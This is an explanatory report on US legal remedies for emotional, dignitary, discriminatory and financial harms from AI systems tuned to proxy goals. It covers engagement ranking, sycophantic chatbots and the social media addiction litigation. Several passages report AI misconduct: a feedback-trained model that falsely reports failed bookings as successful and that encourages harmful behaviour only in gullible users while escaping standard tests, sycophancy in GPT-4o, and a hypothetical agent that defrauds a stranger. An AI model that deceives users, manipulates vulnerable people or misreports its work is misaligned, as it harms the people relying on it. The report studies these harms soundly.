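# Legal remedies for non-physical harms from AI systems that pursue proxy goals

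## What are proxy goals, and how do they cause harm without physical injury?

A proxy goal is a measurable target that developers optimise an AI system for in place of the outcome people care about. Social media companies cannot observe whether an evening on the app did someone any good, so they rank posts by predicted clicks, replies and viewing time. Chatbot companies cannot observe whether advice was wise, so they train their models partly on people's ratings of it. Such targets are easy to measure and usually roughly match the intended outcome. When they don't, people can become depressed, be humiliated, lose money, or be passed over for care or work, all without bodily injury.

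In the United States, where most of the litigation is, people who suffer these losses mainly rely on laws that courts and legislatures made for other problems. Tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, developed largely around physical injury and property damage. It includes product liability, which covers defective goods. Separate statutes forbid discrimination and unfair or deceptive business practices. Lawyers disagree about how much of the harm these laws cover and whether lawsuits after the event can change what developers choose to optimise.

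Ordinary engineering can produce a proxy goal that diverges from users' interests. A team wants users to find their feed worthwhile, so it picks a number that tends to rise when they do and builds a system that adjusts itself to raise that number. Nothing in this process records why the number rose. A post that informs a reader and a post that infuriates one can both produce a reply, and if infuriating posts produce more replies, the system will come to favour them. At first the number and the users' interests may improve together, because the easy gains come from removing things nobody likes. Later gains are more likely to come from cases where raising the number doesn't serve users. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the company's dashboard will still show progress.

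### Feeds that rank by engagement

Engagement optimisation means tuning a product to increase use, and Twitter's feed is the best-studied example. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe it, the 2023 ranking system predicted how likely a user was to engage with a tweet in each of ten ways, such as retweeting it, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In simplified form, each tweet's score was

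score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

where each p is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company chose. The weights matter a great deal. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X, as Twitter is now called, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that ratio, other things equal, a post with a 1 percent chance of drawing a reply outscores a post with a 20 percent chance of drawing a like, even if the reply is an insult.

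Milli and colleagues tested whether users would have chosen what this score selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. This chronological set was the baseline, since it reflects the user's choice of whom to follow without the ranking. Participants read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about every tweet, including what emotions the author expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was attacking the other political side.

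The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of answers about the chronological tweets). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. Hostility towards the other side was 0.24 standard deviations higher in the ranked tweets, and readers felt worse about that side afterwards, by 0.17. In an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 62 percent of the ranked political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the chronological ones, and 46 percent expressed hostility to the opposing side, compared with 38 percent.

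When asked what they wanted to see, participants rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking kept people on the platform longer. The ranking therefore increased use while showing people political posts they said they wanted less than the ones they would have seen otherwise.

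These effects are modest, and measuring them tweet by tweet at one moment does not show whether they last. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, running up to three months, that found no significant effect of ranking on affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other political camp. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week field experiment on X in which moving users from a chronological to a ranked feed raised engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, but did not change affective polarisation.

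Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their values and classified the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), while posts that the ranking promoted were mildly opposed to them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study, the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values. They suggest that people reply in order to argue, and that the ranking then responds to those replies by showing them more such posts. This is plausible, since likes and reposts matched people's values much better than replies did, but the data on participants' own engagement come from only 149 people, and nobody has yet tested the explanation causally.

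Platforms can rank content by other targets, though these have drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side dropped out. In an experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), ranking the most prolific and toxic posters lower reduced users' exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 users, tested five alternative rankings against the platforms' defaults and reported less polarisation without reduced engagement. Such results matter legally because a design-defect claim often depends on whether a safer design was feasible.

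### Chatbots that train on approval

Some companion chatbots have had the same target as the feeds. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. General-purpose assistants raise a slightly different problem because of how developers train them. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Developers then have its own answers scored and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from paid raters, other models, automatic checks of correctness, or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

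If people give higher scores to answers that agree with them, training a chatbot on those scores will push it towards agreement. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or take their side. Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to rewards for approval in training.

People do seem to rate sycophantic answers higher. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one modified to be non-sycophantic. People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. A company that looked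 only at the ratings would have counted the sycophantic version as an improvement.

Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

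OpenAI released the update on the strength of user data, although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had done well on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and appeared to like it, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, began withdrawing the update three days later, and has since called the release the wrong decision. Its "early assessment" is that each of several changes may have contributed, and it says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. In a passage from the first statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

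An outsider cannot rerun OpenAI's training, so the clearest evidence of how this happens comes from a laboratory version. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small open model that had already been through safety training talk to users simulated by another language model. They retrained the model on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model was supposed to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and marked the model down when it mentioned one. After training, the model reported failed bookings as successful.

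The most worrying result came from a second setting, in which users talked about personal problems such as drug use. Williams and colleagues had only 2 percent of the simulated users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, and gave those users background notes suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the harmful behaviour in that 2 percent and gave everyone else appropriate answers. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Attempts to fix the problem also worked poorly. For instance, filtering bad conversations out of the training data stopped the false booking reports, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

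Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they wrote so that their approval could be gamed. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often commercial training does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides limited evidence from real use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, however, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. The data are observational, so they cannot show why.

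Research from late 2026 found that some sycophancy appears before preference training, the usual explanation for it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguished two kinds of sycophancy, which helps explain why earlier studies had disagreed. Models deferred to a claim in the user's question from pretraining onwards, but dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent until the later stages.

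Raters may also be less fond of flattery than this account assumes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, examines three large sets of human judgments. In the set with the strongest preference for agreement, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In the set with the weakest, the preference nearly vanished. Much of the preference for agreement arose where the user was right. Giving a model a profile of the user had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

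Approval ratings can amplify sycophancy, and probably did in GPT-4o, but they are unlikely to be its only source. Yang and colleagues worked with small models, but much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so approval may still have contributed to the results. Developers are not obviously less responsible if the behaviour comes from training data or personalisation, since they still selected the data and built the feature. But a lawsuit that blames approval ratings alone could be blaming the wrong decision.

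### Four kinds of harm

Under Knox and colleagues' definition, an AI companion harms people if they are worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed version. This definition does not require physical injury, and it suits the four kinds of non-physical harm that proxy goals can produce.

- Psychological harm is mental suffering or illness, such as the depression alleged in the case over addictive social media design that went to a jury.
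- Dignitary harm is injury to a person's reputation, privacy, autonomy or standing as an equal, as when a chatbot whose training rewarded confident answers tells an employer, falsely, that a named applicant has a criminal record.
- Discriminatory harm is worse treatment of people in a protected group, as when a program that US hospitals used predicted patients' costs in place of their medical needs and so ranked Black patients below equally sick white ones.
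- Economic harm is lost money or opportunity, as when a travel assistant reports a failed booking as successful and the customer has to buy a dearer ticket at the airport.

One event can fall under several of these categories. The hospital program treated patients unequally, and may also have cost some of them money. The categories matter because American law treats the four so differently that the same design decision can be actionable under one but not another.

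### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order a remedy. The injured person, the plaintiff, sues the defendant and normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases.

Negligence is the tort of carelessness. Lawyers usually divide it into four elements, all of which the plaintiff must prove. First, the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause them this kind of harm. Second, the defendant breached that duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable person or company would have. Third, the breach caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it and that the link between them is close enough for the law to count. Fourth, the plaintiff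 suffered a kind of damage that the law recognises.

In a negligence claim over the GPT-4o update, testers' doubts before release would be useful evidence of breach. But they would not establish that OpenAI owed a duty to protect users from bad advice about their marriages, or that a user who left a spouse that week did so because of the update.

The research on proxy goals is also weakest as evidence of causation. Courts in cases about drugs and chemicals distinguish general causation (the product can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (it caused this plaintiff's harm). The Twitter audit reports average reactions to tweets across hundreds of people, and measured no illness. Cheng and colleagues randomised real people, but over a single conversation, and recorded attitudes. Williams and colleagues had no human users. These studies support the claim that a proxy goal can push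 a system in a harmful direction, but none shows that one teenager's depression came from the weight on replies rather than from school, family or a different app. A plaintiff has to prove that link with medical records, usage logs, expert testimony and the company's internal documents. The internal documents may be essential, because for most commercial chatbots only the developer has the intermediate versions and the training recipes. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through training only because the developers of their three models had published both.

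Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. American courts apply it mainly to sellers of defective products, which is why plaintiffs try to persuade judges that a feed or a chatbot is a product. They still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

A plaintiff who wins usually receives damages, which are money meant to make up for the loss. If the conduct was especially bad, a court may add punitive damages to punish and deter. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, which in principle could require a company to change what its system optimises. Most civil cases settle before any of this happens. In a settlement, the parties agree to drop the case on negotiated terms, typically a payment with no admission of fault. This can bring the plaintiff money quickly, but it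 leaves the legal question undecided for the next person and often keeps the evidence from the public.

Damages, penalties and injunctions that follow a harm are ex post remedies. They can still influence conduct beforehand if developers expect to pay and find it cheaper to avoid the harm. Ex ante regulation applies earlier, through required testing, audits or design standards, such as a rule that made OpenAI test for sycophancy before releasing an update. If someone quit a job because the updated model encouraged it and then sued, they would be seeking an ex post remedy, and the court would first have to decide whether OpenAI owed them a duty of care.

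## Why does negligence law rarely compensate purely emotional or financial loss?

Someone who quit a job because the sycophantic GPT-4o encouraged it would probably lose a negligence claim because the company owed them no duty of care. In the United States, people and companies, including software developers, generally have to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable bodily injury or property damage, but they have no such general duty to prevent purely emotional or financial harm. Courts recognise that duty only in particular situations. In other cases, a judge can dismiss the claim before anyone examines how carefully the company behaved.

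The limits apply when distress or financial loss is the only harm. A cyclist knocked down by a careless driver can recover for a broken leg, and also for the lost wages and nightmares that follow. A person made miserable by a feed has no physical injury on which to base such a claim.

### Emotional distress

Many courts once allowed claims for negligently caused shock only if something had physically struck the plaintiff. Some later relaxed this to the zone-of-danger rule, which required the plaintiff to have been at immediate risk of physical harm. The California Supreme Court case *Dillon v. Legg* (1968) shows how odd the results could be. A driver killed a child, Erin Dillon, as she crossed a road, and her mother and sister sued over the shock of seeing it. The trial court let the sister's claim continue because she might have been close enough to be in danger herself, but dismissed the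 mother's because she had been a few yards further away.

The California Supreme Court condemned the "hopeless artificiality" of the rule and allowed the mother to sue. It suggested that judges in later cases consider whether the plaintiff was near the accident, saw it happen and was closely related to the victim. Courts stretched these guidelines for two decades, until the California Supreme Court made them strict requirements in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989). Maria Thing had rushed to the road and found her son bloody, unconscious and, she believed, dead. She could not recover damages because she had not seen or heard the car hit him.

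Several states still use the zone-of-danger rule, and the U.S. Supreme Court adopted it for railway workers' injury claims under federal law in *Consol. Rail Corp. v. Gottshall* (1994). One of the two workers in that case, Alan Carlisle, had a nervous breakdown and severe depression after working 12- to 15-hour shifts for weeks at a time. Medical experts testified that the job was partly to blame, and a jury awarded him $386,500, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. His case is closer than a car crash to what heavy users of a feed might suffer, because his illness developed gradually and without an accident.

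Some relationships are enough to create a duty to avoid causing emotional distress. Undertakers can be liable to a family for mishandling a body. In *Hedgepeth v. Whitman Walker Clinic*, a case in the D.C. Court of Appeals, a clinic had wrongly told a man that he was HIV positive, and he was severely depressed until another clinic corrected the mistake five years later. He lost twice under the zone-of-danger rule, but the full court revived his claim. It recognised a duty where the defendant has taken on an obligation that necessarily involves the plaintiff's emotional well-being and carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress. A company that sells a chatbot as a confidant might owe such a duty, but the argument would be harder to make against a news feed or a general-purpose assistant.

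Ordinary commercial dealings rarely create a duty to avoid causing purely emotional harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a New Jersey appeals court's decision that a restaurant owed no duty to vegetarians who were distressed after it served them meat.

### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

A separate tort, intentional infliction of emotional distress, does not require physical danger. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant's extreme and outrageous conduct caused severe distress, and that the defendant intended that distress or recklessly disregarded the risk of it. Knox and colleagues write that, for AI companions, this standard requires the company to have "knowingly disregarded an obvious risk" and acted in a way that a civilised community would find intolerable.

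A company that tuned a metric will rarely meet this description. The engineers who gave replies a high weight in Twitter's ranking were not targeting any particular reader. The testers' vague doubts before the GPT-4o update fell far short of knowledge of an obvious risk of severe harm. If a model harmed only a few vulnerable users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, its developer might not know that anything was wrong.

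If a company's internal research found that a feature was making identifiable users seriously ill, and the company kept it because it increased use, a plaintiff could plausibly argue recklessness. The conduct would still have to be outrageous, and courts have often tolerated businesses that exploit people's weaknesses. Knox and colleagues note that gamblers rarely succeed when they sue casinos for creating or exploiting an addiction.

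### Financial loss

The best-known American case on pure economic loss is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm certified a balance sheet that listed the net worth of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, as about $1.07 million when the company was insolvent. An employee had added more than $700,000 of invented sales to the ledger, and the accountants had not checked them against the underlying records. They supplied 32 certified copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one of the copies when it lent Stern money, which it lost.

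A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576. The court accepted that the evidence supported a finding of negligence, but held that the accountants owed Ultramares no duty of care. If they had owed one, Chief Judge Cardozo wrote, a thoughtless slip could have created liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the accountants, who had released only words, as chatbots usually do, with manufacturers, who can be liable when their careless work puts someone in physical danger.

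The court left lenders two ways to recover. Accountants remained liable to them for fraud, including claiming knowledge they did not have. Accountants could also be liable for carelessness if they had prepared the information for a particular person's use. In an earlier case, public weighers gave a buyer of beans a certificate with the wrong weight and had to compensate him for the overpayment, because the purpose of the weighing was to inform that buyer.

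The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927) had already set a similar limit for careless acts. A dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the ship's charterers lost the use of it for two weeks. The dock compensated the owners, but the charterers recovered nothing. The Court held that a wrongdoer who damages property is not liable to someone else merely because that other person had a contract with the owner, at least where the wrongdoer didn't know about the contract. Without this limit, the charterers' customers might have sued next, and then the customers' suppliers.

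### The reasons for both limits

In both kinds of case, judges worry mainly about unlimited liability, because distress and financial loss can spread much further from a careless act than bodily injury usually does. They have also worried that people will invent or exaggerate distress, which is harder to check than a fracture, or sue over trivial upsets. Older Californian decisions, which the California Supreme Court reviewed in *Thing*, add that a moment's carelessness does not seem to deserve ruinous damages, whereas someone who causes harm deliberately has less claim to protection from them. For financial loss, judges also expect people to protect themselves by contract where they can.

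In *Dillon*, the California Supreme Court rejected the argument that courts should bar claims for emotional harm because some would be fraudulent. It reasoned that juries routinely separate honest claims from dishonest ones, and that the risk of some false claims succeeding does not justify barring them all. The fraud argument is in one respect even weaker for chatbots, because the company may have a transcript of everything its product said to the plaintiff, though the transcript will not show how badly the plaintiff was affected.

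The worry about unlimited liability is more serious. If an update like the one to GPT-4o caused serious distress to one in a thousand of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, there would be 500,000 potential plaintiffs.

### Two victims without a claim

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that these limits leave "remedial black holes" when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable, but does not want to abolish the limits. Two hypothetical cases illustrate the argument.

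In the first case, a developer carelessly releases a model that foreseeably draws a minor into sexualised conversation, and the child suffers severe distress. The child is in no physical danger and does not watch a relative being hurt. Courts have rarely held that selling someone a product creates a relationship that would support a duty. An adult who typed the same messages might be liable for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but the child cannot sue the model, which is not a legal person, and the developer's carelessness is not enough for that tort.

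The second case involves an agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out tasks on its own. A user tells it to keep an online business profitable, and it defrauds a stranger to do so. Victims of fraud normally sue the fraudster for deceit, which requires a false statement that the defendant knew to be false or made without caring whether it was true. Neither the user nor the developer made such a statement. The stranger could instead sue the developer for negligence, but the developer is in the same position as the accountants in *Ultramares*. The developer had no dealings with the stranger and owed no duty to protect the stranger from a purely financial loss.

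Both claims would fail even with better evidence of carelessness. An internal email showing that the developer had skipped its fraud tests to meet a launch date would help to prove breach, but the developer would still have owed no duty of care. Ramakrishnan compares the fraud case to a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot says intelligent-sounding things about the market. A listener who bought shares on the parrot's advice would have no claim against the trader. Most people would see a big difference between the parrot and the agent, but the existing rules on duty treat them alike.

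One way to fill the gap would be to hold developers liable for their models' wrongs, as employers are for their employees'. Ramakrishnan thinks this would work poorly, partly because courts would struggle to decide when a model had been negligent. For instance, comparing its error rate with that of human professionals stops making sense once most of those professionals use the model. This approach would also miss others who contributed to the harm, such as an outside testing firm that grossly failed to check the model for a tendency to defraud.

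### Ramakrishnan's proposed duty

A general duty not to cause severe distress would help the child, but Ramakrishnan rejects it as too broad. A company could then face claims for retiring a product that people had become attached to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, some users grieved for the old model as they would for a friend or partner. A general duty not to enable fraud would also be too broad, because victims could sue a programmer who had taught coding to a youth who later used it to steal.

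The proposed duty is narrower. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did it. Both victims could then show that the developer owed them a duty, but they would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss.

Ramakrishnan's best argument for this is that a developer makes the agent, including any disposition to misbehave, and so bears more responsibility for it than an employer does for an employee. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who committed the fraud, although the loss was purely financial. But the victim claimed that the bank knew or should have known that this particular employee was a risk, whereas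 a developer may know only that models have deceived people in some tests. Ramakrishnan considers that enough to make fraud foreseeable, but a cautious judge might want a more specific warning.

Another argument, made by Ramakrishnan, would bar leading developers from denying responsibility for such behaviour because they have promised governments, including the American one, to guard against it. This argument is weaker, as Ramakrishnan partly concedes, because a victim usually could not show that they had relied on any such promise.

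To make breach easier to prove, Ramakrishnan also proposes letting the jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour was clearly flawed, for example when the model encouraged a user's suicide. This "malfunction doctrine" already exists in product liability, and negligence law has a similar rule for accidents that do not ordinarily happen without carelessness. Plaintiffs would not need to find an expert witness, which may be hard because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Neither version creates a duty where none exists, so the doctrine would help the child and the fraud victim only if courts also accepted the new duty.

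### Ordinary engagement optimisation

Some harm from proxy goals would fall within the proposed duty. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model reported failed bookings as successful. A human travel agent who knowingly did the same would commit deceit, and a customer who lost money by reasonably relying on the report would have a recognisable loss. The model's developer could be liable if it had failed to take reasonable care to prevent such behaviour.

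Ordinary engagement optimisation is different because its human equivalent is usually neither a crime nor a tort. A friend who keeps sending infuriating articles commits no tort, and neither does one who takes your side in every quarrel. The harm from a feed may come from thousands of posts over many months, each lawful to show. A court applying the proposed duty would need to identify something the system did that would have been a serious wrong if a person had done it, and often there would be no such act. The malfunction doctrine would not help either, because a feed that increases viewing time is working as its designers intended.

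Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty based on clear safety expectations, an idea that courts already use in product liability. This duty might cover more conduct, since parents could reasonably expect an app for young children not to coax the children into staying up all night, even though no crime resembles it. But most adults know that social media companies want their attention, so it would be difficult to show a clear expectation that a feed will not try to hold it. Sycophancy would be easier to challenge where people plainly expect candour, as when they ask whether a symptom needs a doctor.

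A reason to be wary of extending the duty further is that one covering every product that makes people unhappy by holding their attention would also cover television producers who end episodes on cliffhangers. Unlike television, feeds adjust to each viewer's reactions. A narrower duty could perhaps depend on that difference, though it would need a basis other than a resemblance to crime.

### Soyer and Tettenborn's alternative

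*Artificial intelligence and civil liability* (Soyer and Tettenborn, 2023) starts from English law, which has similar limits, and proposes dividing harms differently. People could recover for death and personal injury from defective AI without proving fault, while liability for injuries to dignity, privacy and reputation would depend on fault. The paper argues that property damage and pure economic loss need no special regime.

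Under their unusual version of fault, a court would ask whether the AI's decision would have been negligent if a person had made it in comparable circumstances. If so, the business responsible for the system would be liable, even if nobody there had been careless. Both the system's supplier and the business using it could be responsible. A plaintiff would therefore not have to find the engineer who made the mistake, whereas liability under Ramakrishnan's duty still depends on the developer's own carelessness.

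For dignitary harm, this would fill gaps in the existing torts. Soyer and Tettenborn's examples are an employer's algorithm that wrongly marks a worker as a malingerer and a mistaken AI diagnosis that causes only distress. They stop short of strict liability because the general law protects people less against distress than against bodily injury, and because data protection law, their closest model, also requires some breach of duty. The child in Ramakrishnan's example would have a good chance of succeeding under this scheme, because no adult taking proper care could have conducted the same conversation and the injury is at least arguably to dignity.

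The fraud victim would probably still recover nothing. Soyer and Tettenborn would leave financial loss to the existing rules because they see no particular extra threat from AI. If a port's computer wrongly blocked a lawful cargo from being landed, the cargo's owner would have no new claim. A stockbroker whose algorithm bought a client a wildly unsuitable investment would be liable, but only because stockbrokers already owe their clients a duty.

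This fits awkwardly with their starting principle, that the same decision should have the same legal consequences whether a person or a machine makes it. A human who defrauded the stranger would be liable for deceit. If an agent does the same and nobody is liable, the stranger has lost a remedy because a machine replaced the human. The claim that AI adds no particular threat of financial loss was also easier to defend in 2023, before companies began selling agents that can deal with strangers on a user's behalf. Ramakrishnan therefore has the better argument on this point.

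Neither proposal is mainly a way to control product design. Soyer and Tettenborn want regulators to set safety standards and courts to focus on compensation. Ramakrishnan also wants regulation, partly because the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating risks.

Engagement optimisation would be difficult to challenge under Soyer and Tettenborn's scheme too. A human editor who chose provocative articles because they sold newspapers would not ordinarily be negligent towards readers, so a comparison with human conduct would tend to defeat a negligence claim over the feed. If a court treated a user's clinical depression as a personal injury, the user would not need to prove fault, but would still have to show that the AI was defective. Soyer and Tettenborn define a defect partly as a failure to perform the function reasonably expected of the system. A feed that keeps people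 scrolling performs the function its owner chose, so the claim could succeed only if the court defined that function by what users wanted from the feed.

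## How did claims about addictive social media design reach a jury?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) shields online platforms from liability for what other people post, which is nearly everything in a feed. Anyone who sues over a feed has to overcome this protection before a court will consider whether the company owed them a duty of care. The lawyers who won the first social media addiction verdict, in Los Angeles in March 2026, did so by suing over the design of the apps instead of the posts.

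### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a defamatory message because the company moderated its message boards. The statute forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger defames you on Facebook, you can sue the stranger but not Facebook.

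Courts have often read this law broadly enough to cover the software that selects and delivers posts. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a website had recommended a group about heroin to a man and emailed him when someone answered his post there. He died after taking drugs he bought from another user. His mother lost in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court regarded the recommendations and emails as ways of passing on what users had written.

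Two years later, the same court allowed a claim to proceed in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and parents alleged that it had encouraged their sons to drive over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. The court held that Section 230 did not apply, because Snap could have made its app safer without altering anything its users posted.

Lawyers for young social media users built on *Lemmon* to challenge infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay, constant notifications, beauty filters and algorithmic recommendation. A company can stop videos from playing automatically without removing or reordering any of them, but recommendation is much harder to separate from content. If Twitter had cut the heavy weight it gave to replies, different posts would have reached the top of people's feeds. A lawsuit over the proxy goal itself is therefore more vulnerable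 to a Section 230 defense than one over the features around it.

### Two sets of cases

Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court manages the cases in California's state courts, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers manages the federal ones from Oakland. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) put the state cases at about 3,300 and the federal ones at about 2,400. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) put the federal total at more than 3,000. The main defendants in both sets of cases are Meta (which owns Instagram and Facebook), Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap.

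Neither set is a class action, so each plaintiff must prove their own case. In each set, a single judge handles the shared work, such as exchanging documents and resolving disputes over experts. Trying thousands of cases would take decades, so the courts begin with bellwether trials, whose results help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

The two judges ruled on Section 230 within about a month of each other in late 2023, and divided the claims differently. Rogers, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, went through the features one at a time. She allowed design-defect claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and obstacles to deleting an account, because a company could fix these without changing what it published. But she held that Section 230 barred design-defect claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive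 engagement. Plaintiffs in the federal cases could still argue that the companies should have warned users about engagement optimisation.

In October 2023, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected all the product liability claims because she held that social media platforms are not "products." That ruled out strict liability, but she allowed the negligence claims and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks. She concluded that Section 230 did not bar a claim that a feature harmed users regardless of what the posts contained. In July 2024, she ruled on which features Section 230 kept out of the case.

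But in June 2024, Kuhl dismissed the claims of school districts that had sued over what students' social media use had cost them (Goldman, 2024, *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*). Like the losses of the ship's charterers in *Robins*, the districts' losses were financial and followed from an injury to someone else. School districts' claims have continued in the federal litigation.

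Kuhl applied the same division to the evidence. The companies asked her to exclude most of the plaintiffs' expert witnesses, partly arguing that harmful posts had influenced the experts' conclusions. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025), she let experts testify about the platforms' design but ruled that a company's decision to allow certain content could not make it negligent. In November 2025 she refused to end the cases without a trial and sent three to juries.

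### Other courts on design and content

Appeals courts disagree about where design ends and content begins. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let part of a lawsuit proceed over a ten-year-old who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. It reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), however, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Meta from a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered worshippers at a church in Charleston.

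Massachusetts' highest court accepted the distinction between design and content in April 2026, in the state's suit over Instagram. It held that the alleged harm came from Meta's design of the platform and not from the information published on it, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). Later that month, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Rohingya plaintiffs who blamed Facebook for violence against their villages in Myanmar. The court ruled for Meta because the content at issue came from third parties, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026).

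The different harms alleged help reconcile these two results. The Rohingya plaintiffs could not explain how they were hurt without describing posts that incited violence. The Massachusetts claim was about compulsive use, which a lawyer can at least describe without mentioning any particular post.

The companies in the federal addiction cases asked the Ninth Circuit to rule before any trial on whether Section 230 covers design. In August 2026 the court declined to decide that question. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability" (quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026), so the companies would have to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

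### The verdict in *K.G.M. v. Meta*

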